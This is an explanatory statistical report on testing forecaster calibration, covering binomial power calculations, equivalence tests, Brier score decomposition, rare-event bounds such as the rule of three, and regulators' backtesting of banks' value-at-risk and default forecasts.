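# How many resolved outcomes it takes to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated

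## What calibration means and what a test of it decides

Forecasters who give probabilities, such as weather services, doctors and gamblers, can aim to be calibrated even though they can't expect to be right every time. They are calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. People who act on a forecast mostly assume it is calibrated. For example, someone who insures against a 10% risk is relying on such events happening about 10% of the time.

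Checking calibration requires a record of forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives ten separate events a probability of 10% each, and three of them happen. A calibrated forecaster would see one on average, but with only ten events could see three through bad luck. We can calculate how often luck alone would produce such a record, but whether to call the forecaster miscalibrated also depends on what we want the calculation to decide.

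Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and a single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Wharton, the business school, has published a discussion of a forecast that gave a law a 25% chance of being upheld. When the law was upheld, a critic called the forecast "wrong". That was a mistake, because events given a 25% chance should happen one time in four.

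### Calibration and telling events apart

The word covers several properties of different strictness. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for people who build medical risk models, distinguish four levels, of which two matter most here. Calibration on average means that the average stated probability equals the overall frequency of the event. Calibration at each stated probability is stricter: of every 100 patients told that their risk is 10%, about ten should turn out to have the condition, and the same match must hold at every other figure. In symbols, if *p* is the stated probability,

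$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ the forecaster uses.}$$

Neither property requires the forecaster to know much. Telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't is a separate skill, usually called discrimination, and a forecaster can be better at it while being worse calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe an example from a comparison of two models of heart-disease risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham discriminated very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be selected using NICE Framingham, compared with 110 using QRISK2-2011.

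A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. If 100 of 1,000 events happen and forecaster A says 10% every time, A is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts never separate one event from another. Galbraith and van Norden (2008) note in *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* that always stating the long-run frequency of recessions is correctly calibrated but cannot distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones.

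Forecaster B says 55% about 100 of the events, of which 80 happen, and 5% about the other 900, of which 20 happen. B's average stated probability is 10%, which matches the share of events that happen, so B is calibrated on average. B is miscalibrated at both stated probabilities, since the 55% events happen 80% of the time and the 5% events about 2% of the time, but most people would still prefer B's forecasts.

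The Brier score prefers B too. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.0425. Anyone who read the lower score as better calibration would have the two forecasters the wrong way round. The reason is visible once the score is split into parts, as Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, do for a broad class of forecasts:

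$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.09 for both forecasters. Miscalibration and discrimination are both zero for A. For B, miscalibration adds 0.0069 to the score and discrimination subtracts 0.0544.

The difficulty of the questions also affects the Brier score, often more than anything the forecaster does. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that misstating a probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. For a forecaster who states the true probabilities, the expected score is 0.07 higher on events with a 20% chance than on events with a 10% chance.

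Hoessly also simulated forecasters on 1,000 independent events whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster stated the true probabilities and had a median Brier score of 0.166. Another added ten percentage points to each and had a median of 0.176. Because of chance variation, the 95% ranges of their scores overlapped (0.154 to 0.179 and 0.163 to 0.189). The difference between average forecast and event frequency clearly distinguished them, ranging from −0.025 to 0.025 for the truthful forecaster and from 0.07 to 0.12 for the biased one. So 1,000 outcomes can be enough to test calibration but too few to compare Brier scores.

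A third simulated forecaster randomly added ten points to the true probability or subtracted ten from it, and got the same Brier score as the biased forecaster, 0.176. Except at the two ends of the scale, this third forecaster is calibrated, because a stated 40% comes equally often from events with a true chance of 30% and events with a true chance of 50%, which average 40%. The Brier score alone therefore can't distinguish the biased forecaster, who is miscalibrated, from one who is only noisy.

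### The two ways a test goes wrong

A statistician who tests calibration starts by assuming that the forecaster is calibrated. In the opening case, this null hypothesis is that each of the ten events had a 10% chance of happening. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a record at least as bad as the one seen, which here means three or more events. The statistician has to decide which records count as bad before looking at the outcomes. If the worry is that the forecaster understates risks, only an excess of events counts, and the test is one-sided. If errors in either direction matter, too few events also count, and the test is two-sided.

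The tester also picks a cut-off in advance, commonly 5%, and convicts the forecaster if the p-value is at or below it. In this report, to convict is to reject the hypothesis of calibration. The cut-off caps the false-conviction rate, which is the chance of convicting a calibrated forecaster. The opposite error, a missed conviction, is failing to convict a miscalibrated one. Power is the chance of convicting a forecaster who is miscalibrated by a stated amount. With a fixed number of outcomes, a stricter cut-off makes false convictions less likely but missed convictions more likely.

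*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these quantities, two of which matter for forecasting records. One is to read a p-value of 0.07 as a 7% chance that the forecaster is calibrated. The calculation assumes calibration, so it can't give that probability. The other is to think that with a 5% cut-off, only 5% of the forecasters judged miscalibrated are actually calibrated. Suppose 90 of 100 forecasters are calibrated, and the test has 50% power against the other ten. On average it flags five of the miscalibrated forecasters and four or five of the calibrated ones, so nearly half of those flagged are calibrated.

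Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once. A small p-value may mean that the probabilities were wrong, that one cause set off all three events, or that someone picked out this record because it looked bad.

### Why "how many outcomes?" is an unfinished question

The number of outcomes needed to show miscalibration depends on how wrong the forecaster might be, so it can't be given until that is specified. If the forecaster says 10% and the true probability is 30%, a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate needs a couple of dozen independent outcomes to reach 80% power. If the true probability is 11%, the same test needs several thousand. The random error in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of outcomes, so halving the gap one wants to detect roughly quadruples the number required. No finite record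 is enough to detect an arbitrarily small gap.

The same dependence appears in larger studies. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) simulates a test with a 5% false-conviction rate on independent samples, using estimates with errors of several sizes. The test reliably detected the largest error with more than 10,000 observations, but its power against the smallest was only about 0.6 with 50,000.

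How large a miscalibration matters depends on how the forecasts will be used, and can't be settled by statistics alone. If a decision would be the same at 10% and at 12%, there is little point in collecting thousands of outcomes to tell them apart. The judgement is also needed when data are plentiful, because an ordinary test will then find practically every forecaster miscalibrated. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, show this with a large data set on low birth weight. A standard test clearly rejected the prediction model, but with their own method they found it remarkably close to calibrated in the range of small risks that mattered most.

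### Convicted, not convicted, shown to be calibrated

A test that fails to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated does not show that the forecaster is calibrated. If three events out of ten happen, a true frequency of 30% fits best, but 20% and 40% also fit comfortably. If a test does not reject 10%, then 10% is only one of many frequencies consistent with the data. This confusion is common. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers report a non-significant result as showing no effect.

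To show that a forecaster is calibrated, a tester can use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the forecaster is *not* calibrated. Exact calibration can't be proved, because no record is enough to distinguish 10% from 10.01%, so the tester first sets a tolerance. The tester must then use the record to reject both the hypothesis that the true frequency is at or above the upper limit and the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower limit.

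*Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) calculates how many outcomes it takes to show that an expert is well calibrated. The experts gave ranges for unknown quantities and said they were 90% confident that each range held the true value, so a calibrated expert's ranges should contain it 90% of the time. An expert counted as well calibrated if their true rate was less than five percentage points from 90%, and the test had at most a 5% chance of passing an expert whose rate was at or outside those limits.

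Two studies of experts illustrate the different verdicts. In a study of the Great Barrier Reef, one expert's 90% ranges contained the true value in 5 cases out of 13. If the questions were independent, a calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 such records, so any ordinary test would find this expert miscalibrated. In a Japanese study of sites for radioactive waste, the ranges of the two best of 21 experts contained the true value in 14 and 12 cases out of 16. A one-sided test at 5% does not find either expert miscalibrated, but the equivalence test does not show that either is close to calibrated. The expert with 14 hits, as close to 90% as 16 questions allow, fell on the boundary of the equivalence test's passing region, where a random draw decides the result, and the draw produced a fail.

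Nobody can pass outright with so few questions. The table gives the hit counts that pass under Dharmarathne and colleagues' rules, leaving out the random draws at the boundary. The last column is a binomial calculation that assumes independent questions and an expert whose true hit rate is exactly 90%.

| Ranges given | Hits that show calibration | Chance that a true 90% expert gets them |
|---|---|---|
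| 80 or fewer, at the sizes they tried | none | 0% |
| 100 | 91 | 13% |
| 150 | 135 to 137 | 31% |
| 200 | 179 to 184 | 51% |
| 250 | 223 to 231 | 63% |

Getting that chance to 80% takes more than 300 ranges. Eight are enough to detect miscalibration in an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, with 86% power and less than a 5% chance of wrongly finding a calibrated expert miscalibrated. Clearing an expert takes far more ranges because it means ruling out errors just beyond the tolerance, whereas an error this large shows up in a small sample. A wider tolerance would require fewer ranges but would pass worse experts.

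Studies that elicit expert judgement often check only whether the hit rate equals the stated confidence. Dharmarathne and colleagues show that this check gets worse as data accumulate. An expert who is calibrated at 90% confidence gets exactly 9 out of 10 right about 39% of the time, but exactly 90 out of 100 only about 13% of the time.

It takes even more outcomes to show that a forecaster is well calibrated across the whole range of probabilities than at a single one. Dimitriadis and colleagues' method assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher true frequencies, and they say it needs at least 5,000 independent observations to give usefully narrow bounds. Van Calster and colleagues cite a lower suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for drawing a precise curve of observed against stated risk. If the event happens 10% of the time, that means about 2,000 forecasts.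 The number needed may depend partly on the choice of method. *Decisions about equivalence* compared three approaches and found that a Bayesian one had more power than the pair of one-sided tests, which discriminated poorly in small samples.

### What counts as one outcome

All these counts are of resolved outcomes, not forecasts. A resolved outcome is a forecast event that someone has determined did or did not happen. A forecaster who revises one probability every day for a year has made 365 forecasts about one outcome, and needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which of them goes into the test. Ten questions that all depend on the same election also provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The test does not require knowing how the forecaster arrived at the numbers. Gneiting and Resin follow this principle, judging forecasts only by the pairs of forecast and outcome.

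Such a pair requires a numerical forecast, because a forecaster who says "likely" can claim afterwards to have meant 55% or 95%. Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a chart tying such words to numerical probabilities. According to Wharton's account, the proposal failed at the time, and the intelligence agencies adopted numbers only much later.

A deadline is just as necessary. A claim that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved false, so a record of such claims, once resolved, contains only events that happened, and every probability in it looks too low.

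Finally, a test needs a rule for deciding what happened. The guidance page *'Operationalizable' questions* borrows a check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does badly on this check because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, reserve the decision for the site's administrators and reject most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. If the judge instead decides what a question means after seeing events, part of the record reflects the judge's choices, and the 5% false-conviction rate no longer describes the test.

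## One repeated probability: exact power of the binomial test

The easiest record to test is one in which the forecaster gave every event the same probability and no event's outcome affects another's. The order of the outcomes then gives no information about the forecaster, so the test uses only the number of events that happened.

Suppose the forecaster gave each of *n* independent events the probability *p*. If the forecaster is calibrated, any particular sequence in which *k* events happen and the rest do not has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives the binomial distribution:

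$$P(k \text{ events happen}) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For a one-sided test of whether the forecaster understates risk, the p-value is the sum of these terms from the observed count up to *n*. For a two-sided test, Krishnamoorthy and Peng (*Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*) also sum the terms from the observed count down to 0, then double the smaller sum.

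The introduction to *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) uses the example of 100 independent events forecast at 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject calibration if anywhere from 72 to 88 of the events occur.

The conviction rules in this section still rarely convict a calibrated forecaster if the true chances differ from event to event but average *p*, because the count then varies slightly less than the binomial formula implies. Dependence between events is a more serious problem, because it makes extreme counts more common.

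### Ten events at 10%

The forecaster who gave ten events a 10% chance each saw three of them happen. The chance of exactly three is 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or 0.057. Adding the chances of four to ten brings the p-value to 0.070, which is too high to show miscalibration at the 5% level. Four events would have been enough, because the chance of four or more is 0.013.

The same rule works for a two-sided test, since doubling 0.013 gives 0.026. If the forecaster is calibrated, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten events happens, so ten outcomes can never show that a forecaster overstates a 10% risk.

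The power of the rule is the probability of four or more events given the true frequency. The table also gives the figures for a laxer rule, which takes three or more events as evidence of miscalibration.

| True frequency, when the forecaster says 10% | Chance of four or more in ten | Chance of three or more in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (calibrated) | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 12% | 32% |
| 30% | 35% | 62% |
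| 40% | 62% | 83% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |

With ten outcomes, the test therefore fails about two times in three to detect a forecaster who understates a risk by a factor of three. It reliably detects only larger errors, such as saying 10% when the true probability is nearer 50%.

### Stated ranges as a binomial test

Errors that large are common when people state ranges for unknown quantities. If a person is calibrated, each of their 90% ranges has a 10% chance of missing the true value, so counting misses in ten ranges is the same test as counting events in ten forecasts of 10%. Four misses in ten are enough to show that the person is miscalibrated.

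According to the news site Quartz, the average person's 90% ranges contain the truth about half the time. A test with ten independent questions would detect this miscalibration 83% of the time, and would wrongly identify a well-calibrated person as miscalibrated 1.3% of the time.

The Messy Matters post *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident* reports a quiz of this form that 218 readers completed. Their ranges contained the answer 41% of the time. Of these readers, 76% got five or fewer hits, a score that a calibrated person would get about once in 600 attempts. Nobody got all ten, although 35% of calibrated people would.

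How badly people did depended on the question. Only 23% of the ranges contained the length of the Nile, while 75% contained the number of OPEC countries. Someone could make people look more overconfident by picking more questions like the one about the Nile. Since all 218 readers answered the same ten questions, their 2,180 ranges are far from 2,180 independent outcomes.

Practice improves people's ranges, which also makes the remaining error harder to detect. Wang, Reich and Horton (2017), in *Enriching Students’ Conceptual Understanding of Confidence Intervals*, ran ten-question rounds in three statistics courses. Classes averaged between 3.3 and 4.5 hits in the first round. In the course that repeated the exercise five times, the average rose from 3.6 to 6.0. A student whose true hit rate is 60% is still far below 90%, but one round of ten questions would show that the student is miscalibrated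 only 62% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a student can cheat by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is obviously wrong, which will almost certainly score nine out of ten. They suggest asking 15 questions and scoring a random ten, which makes the score less predictable. But a student who mixes very wide and obviously wrong ranges in the right proportion still has a true hit rate of 90%, so the binomial test can't detect the cheating. Detecting it requires a measure that also penalises width.

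### How many outcomes a given error needs

To plan a test, we can turn the calculation round and ask how many outcomes give a chosen power. The usual formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Let *q* be the true frequency, and suppose it is higher than *p*. The observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ if the forecaster is calibrated, so a two-sided test at level α convicts when the observed frequency is more than $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ of these above *p*. (At α = 5% this multiplier is 1.96.)

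If the true frequency is *q*, the observed frequency instead varies around *q*, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For the test to have power 1 − β, the cut-off must lie $z_{1-\beta}$ of these standard deviations below *q*. (For 80% power this multiplier is 0.84.) The gap between *p* and *q* therefore has to cover both distances:

$$q-p = z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

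Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left[\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{p(1-p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-p}\right]^2$$

The same formula works when *q* is below *p*, because only the size of the gap matters. For a one-sided test, $z_{1-\alpha}$ replaces $z_{1-\alpha/2}$, which lowers the 1.96 to 1.64.

The formula also appears in *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. In its example, a factory's defect rate may have risen from 10% to 20%, and a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power needs 102 items. Because the formula uses a smooth normal curve to approximate whole-number counts, NIST also gives a correction that adds 1 divided by the difference between the two rates, which raises the sample size to 112.

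The table applies the formula to five calibration errors, assuming a two-sided 5% false-positive rate, 80% power and independent outcomes. The last column gives the exact test's actual power at the uncorrected number of outcomes, using a doubled one-sided p-value.

| Stated | True | Outcomes needed | With NIST's correction | Exact power at the uncorrected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86 | 96 | 76% |
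| 50% | 60% | 194 | 204 | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 783 | 803 | 79% |
| 90% | 70% | 24 | 29 | 61% |
| 1% | 2% | 979 | 1,079 | 75% |

The uncorrected formula underestimates the number of outcomes needed in every row, slightly for the larger samples and badly for the smallest. When the binomial terms are summed directly, the exact test first reaches 80% power at 29 outcomes for 90% against 70%, at 94 for 10% against 20%, and at roughly 1,100 for 1% against 2%. NIST's corrected formula gives close to the same number in all three cases.

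Part of the shortfall comes from doubling the p-value. With 24 events forecast at 90%, the test then rejects calibration only at seven or more misses. A calibrated forecaster has a 2.8% chance of six or more misses, just over the 2.5% allowed on each side. The 2.5% on the other side goes unused, because a calibrated forecaster has an 8% chance of no misses at all, so even that record can't justify rejection. Rejecting calibration at six or more misses would give a total false-rejection rate of 2.8% and 77% power.

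Krishnamoorthy and Peng reach a similar conclusion. For two-sided tests they prefer the score test, which measures how many standard deviations the count is from its expected value, because it often needs fewer outcomes than the exact test. With 24 outcomes, the score test rejects calibration at six misses. They also compared the formula with exact sample sizes for the score test for nine pairs of probabilities, and the formula was never off by more than a tenth.

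### Why small gaps and middling probabilities are expensive

Halving the gap from ten points to five raises the number for a 50% forecast from 194 to 783, because the gap is squared in the formula. A better test would not avoid this increase. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) starts from a known result about the fewest samples with which any test can tell two distributions apart at equal error rates, and extends it to unequal ones. Up to a constant factor, this minimum is inversely proportional to the Hellinger divergence, a measure of distance between the distributions. For two nearby probabilities, the divergence is proportional to $(q-p)^2/[p(1-p)]$.

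Detecting a given gap in percentage points takes the most data for forecasts near 50%, because the *p*(1 − *p*) in that expression, the variance of a single outcome, is largest at 50%. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Under the table's assumptions, telling 50% from 51% takes about 19,600 outcomes, twenty times as many as telling 1% from 2%.

The comparison reverses if the error is measured as a ratio. A forecaster who says 10% when the truth is 20% and one who says 1% when the truth is 2% both give half the true probability, but detecting the second error takes more than ten times as many outcomes. For rare events the ratio is often what matters, since doubling the risk doubles the expected losses.

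A year of daily data provides only a weak test of a probability as low as 1%. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has a test in which a bank states each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates exact binomial probabilities for the number of days in 250 on which losses exceed the stated figure, assuming that days are independent. If five or more such days lead to rejection, an accurate model is rejected 10.8% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 2% passes 43.9% of the time. Raising the threshold to ten days nearly eliminates false rejections, but the 2% model then passes 97% of the time and a 3% model passes 77.9% of the time.

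The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, so it uses three zones. Up to four days is green, five to nine is amber and ten or more is red. The amber zone begins at five because an accurate model has five or fewer such days about 96% of the time, which meets the rule's 95% cutoff. A 5% test, which would flag an accurate model at most 5% of the time, would begin at six.

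Banks' forecasts of loan defaults have the opposite problem, because some records are large enough to convict over trifles. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, run one-sided binomial tests at 5% on groups of borrowers to whom a bank gives the same probability of default. They illustrate the test with a stated probability of 0.83% and an observed default rate of 0.92%. The bank passes with 500 borrowers or with 3,000, and fails with 50,000. (By the formula, a one-sided test at 5% needs about 65,000 independent borrowers for 80% power against a true rate of 0.92%.)

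In one real group of 9,493 borrowers, the bank had stated a default probability of 1.54%, and 166 borrowers (1.75%) defaulted. The group failed the test, but it would have passed if the stated probability had been 0.036 percentage points higher. A pass or fail result doesn't show how narrow the failure was, so Casellina and colleagues also calculate how much each failure would change the bank's capital ratio. They also warn that defaults tend to cluster in bad years, which makes the plain binomial test fail too many groups. The plain test flags 16.7% of the loans by value, and allowing for the clustering cuts that to about 3%.

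The errors in AI models' stated ranges are much larger. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions that news reports later resolved. One question was about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The best model's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%. With a two-sided test at 5%, 80% power and independent questions, the formula requires about 73 questions to show miscalibration at the best model's hit rate and about 13 at the worst model's. Some of the questions surely share causes, but even if they were worth only 100 independent ones, a hit rate of 79% would be enough to show miscalibration.

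A single hit rate can hide errors that offset each other. In the same benchmark, most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. A model could be right 90% of the time overall while being overconfident about large numbers and underconfident about small ones, and the pooled binomial test would miss both errors.

Wider ranges do not necessarily contain the result more often. *Predictive Credit* (2026) examined 80% ranges for the results of machine-learning experiments, made with different amounts of background material. Between 45.8% and 53.5% of the ranges contained the result. The fullest material made the ranges about 21% wider on average but did not detectably increase the share that contained the result. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are right half the time, it takes about 17 independent outcomes to show miscalibration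 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

### Why an extra outcome can lower the power

Against a true hit rate of 50%, eight 90% ranges give 86% power, but nine give only 75% and ten give 83%. Power drops at nine because the test then needs four misses, rather than three, to reject calibration. A calibrated person has a 3.8% chance of missing three or more of eight ranges, which is within the 5% limit, but a 5.3% chance of missing three or more of nine. Requiring a fourth miss lowers the false-positive rate to 0.8%, well below the limit, but also makes miscalibration harder to detect.

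Exact tests are conservative because the count is always a whole number. The tester can rarely set the chance of wrongly calling a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated at exactly 5%, and must use the next available value below it.

Adding outcomes can also lower the power in larger samples. The statistical software company SAS gives an example in its documentation of an airline whose rate of late arrivals used to be 30% and may have fallen to 20%. Assuming independent flights, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level has 80.4% power with 119 flights, and the airline can claim an improvement if 27 or fewer are late. That limit stays at 27 up to 122 flights, so the test gets stricter with each added flight and the power falls to 76.2%. At 123 flights the limit rises to 28 and the power to 81.2%. The power stays above 80% only from 130 flights onward.

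These jumps come at the same sample sizes whatever the true frequency is, so a tester can choose a favourable number of outcomes in advance. The guess about the true frequency matters more than this choice. With 119 flights, the power is about 92% if the true rate of late arrivals is 18%, but only 62% if it is 22%.

A common remedy for the exact test's conservatism is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For three events in ten at 10%, it is 0.013 plus half of 0.057, or 0.041, so the test now finds the forecaster miscalibrated. Power against a true frequency of 30% rises from 35% to 62%, but the false-positive rate is 7.0%, above the 5% limit. Across many sample sizes, the mid-p version's false-positive rate tends to stay closer to 5% than the exact test's, though it is sometimes above 5%. That may be good enough for screening many forecasters, but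 a tester who accuses one forecaster of miscalibration should at least report the 7% rate.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same events

People who run forecasting tournaments usually want to know which of two forecasters is better, which takes a different calculation. A reader commenting on an article by Metaculus worked out a simple case. Independent events each have a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while the other always says 55%. The second forecaster gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201.

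The accurate forecaster ranks first 76% of the time after 51 events and 92% of the time after 201. On the same records, a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level would find the other forecaster miscalibrated about 25% of the time after 51 events and about 80% after 201. Ranking is easier because a slight advantage in the record is enough to put one forecaster first, even if the two are equally good. The test finds a forecaster miscalibrated only if a calibrated forecaster would rarely produce the same record.

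Ranking two forecasters also doesn't show whether the winner is calibrated. If one says 45%, the other says 55% and the true frequency is 50%, they are equally wrong and no number of events could show that one is better, although about 780 would be enough to show that either is miscalibrated at the 5% significance level with 80% power. If the true frequency is 30%, the forecaster who says 45% would almost always win a long contest despite being 15 points too high.

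The article simulates a more realistic contest, on events whose true probabilities vary from 0 to 1. One forecaster states the true probabilities, and the others add random errors of different sizes. Over 50 independent questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time.

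One commenter asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal is worth caring about. The author replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even that. The reply is right, because a two-sided test at the 5% level on 100 independent outcomes has only about an even chance of distinguishing 60% from 50%, and a decision that depends on the forecast may come long before another 100 questions resolve.

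## Rare events: what no occurrences, or one, can show

Records of low-probability forecasts often contain no events. If a calibrated forecaster gives 50 independent events a 1% chance each, there is about a 60% chance that none happens. An empty record is still evidence against a high true probability, because it would be unlikely if the true probability were high.

Let *p* be the true probability and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of no events is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

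$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Independent trials, no events | Rule of three | Exact 95% limit | Exact 99% limit |
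|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.52% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.0030% | 0.0046% |

The 3 becomes 4.6 for a 99% limit and 2.3 for a 90% limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula for early medical trials, where 95% may not be the right confidence level.

The limit covers only events that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. If they would have noticed only half of the harms, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The same correction applies when an AI company reports no incidents in 100,000 conversations.

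### Overstated and understated risks

Suppose a forecaster says 1% every time. Showing that the forecaster overstates the risk, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 299 independent trials without an event, because that is when $0.99^n$ first falls below 5%. A single event in the first five trials is enough to show, at the same level, that the forecaster understates the risk, because a calibrated forecaster has only a 4.9% chance of seeing any events in five trials.

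| Stated probability | Event-free trials that convict of overstating | One event convicts of understating if it comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | never |
| 5% | 59 | the first trial |
| 1% | 299 | the first 5 trials |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | the first 51 trials |

Both columns assume independent trials and a 5% false-conviction rate on the side being tested. The last column also assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance.

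The difference arises because a trial without an event was 99% likely under the forecast, so it barely counts against the forecaster, whereas an event was only 1% likely and counts much more. A 1% forecast can also be at most one percentage point too high, but up to 99 points too low.

Large underestimates are easy to detect. If a forecaster says 1% and the true probability is 10%, a tester who runs 29 independent trials and rejects the forecast after two or more events has 80% power, with a 3.4% chance of rejecting a correct forecast. Overestimates take more trials. A tester who rejects the 1% forecast if the event never occurs in 299 trials will always do so when the event is impossible, but only 74% of the time when its true probability is 0.1%, and 22% of the time when it is 0.5%. Getting 80% power against a true 0.5% takes nearly 2,000 independent trials in a one-sided test at the 5%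 level, and no estimate of human extinction could be tested that many times.

### What a single event proves

If an event given a 1% chance happens on the first trial, the p-value is 1%, so the forecaster is judged miscalibrated at the 5% level. But we learn very little about what the probability should have been. Its 95% lower confidence limit is 5%, so the right forecast might have been 5%, 50% or 95%.

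Events with a 1% chance also do happen. Among 1,000 calibrated forecasters who each make one such forecast about a separate event, about ten will see it happen, and the test will convict all ten falsely. Whether a given conviction is likely to be right depends on how common bad forecasters are. Suppose 95% of the people who say 1% are calibrated, and the other 5% face a true risk of 20%. After an event, the chance that the forecaster is one of the miscalibrated ones is

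$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 51\%.$$

If an event forecast at 1% happens, its probability under any rival hypothesis is at most 100%, or 100 times the forecast. The same limit applies to an e-value, a measure of evidence used in sequential tests. A factor of 100 is strong evidence, but someone with good reason to trust the forecaster could reasonably remain unconvinced.

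All of this assumes that the tester chose the forecast before knowing the outcome. If a critic picks a forecast *because* the event happened, the record is certain to contain an event even if the forecaster is calibrated, so the 1% p-value is not evidence of miscalibration.

The remedy is to count the comparable forecasts that nobody complained about. Suppose the forecaster gave 100 independent events a 1% chance each. If the forecaster is calibrated, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens, and a one-sided test at the 5% level shows miscalibration only if four or more do. With five or fewer such forecasts, one event is enough. A critic who doesn't know how many forecasts there were can't calculate a p-value.

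### How regulators test banks' loss forecasts

Banks and their regulators have a well-developed routine for testing forecasts of rare events. A bank's value-at-risk is the daily loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and backtesting compares how often exceptions occur with the stated rate.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed two tests, one of which is based on the time until the first exception. If a bank states a 1% chance of an exception each day, the test rejects that figure when the first exception comes within six days, or when it takes 439 days or more. These cut-offs rest on an approximation. If days are independent, the test wrongly rejects an accurate bank's figure about 7% of the time, not the intended 5%.

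*Measuring Traded Market Risk*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, applied this test to five portfolios of an Australian bank. Its published test values imply a stated rate of 0.5%. Portfolio A had its first exception on day 4 and portfolio B on day 5, and the test rejected the stated rate for both. B went on to have 27 exceptions in 673 days, when about three were expected, so its early exception was a good warning. A had five in 653 days, also against about three expected, and none in its last 250 days. Five is well within the range of chance, so A's early exception was probably a false alarm.

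Kupiec's other test uses the whole record. It compares how probable the record is at the exception rate that fits it best, *x*/*n* for *x* exceptions in *n* days, with how probable it is at the stated rate *p*:

$$LR = 2\ln\frac{(x/n)^x\,(1-x/n)^{n-x}}{p^x\,(1-p)^{n-x}}$$

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the stated one and grows as the two move apart. The test rejects the stated rate at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84. For 250 days with a stated 1% chance of an exception each day, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so seven is the fewest that would reject 1% as too low.

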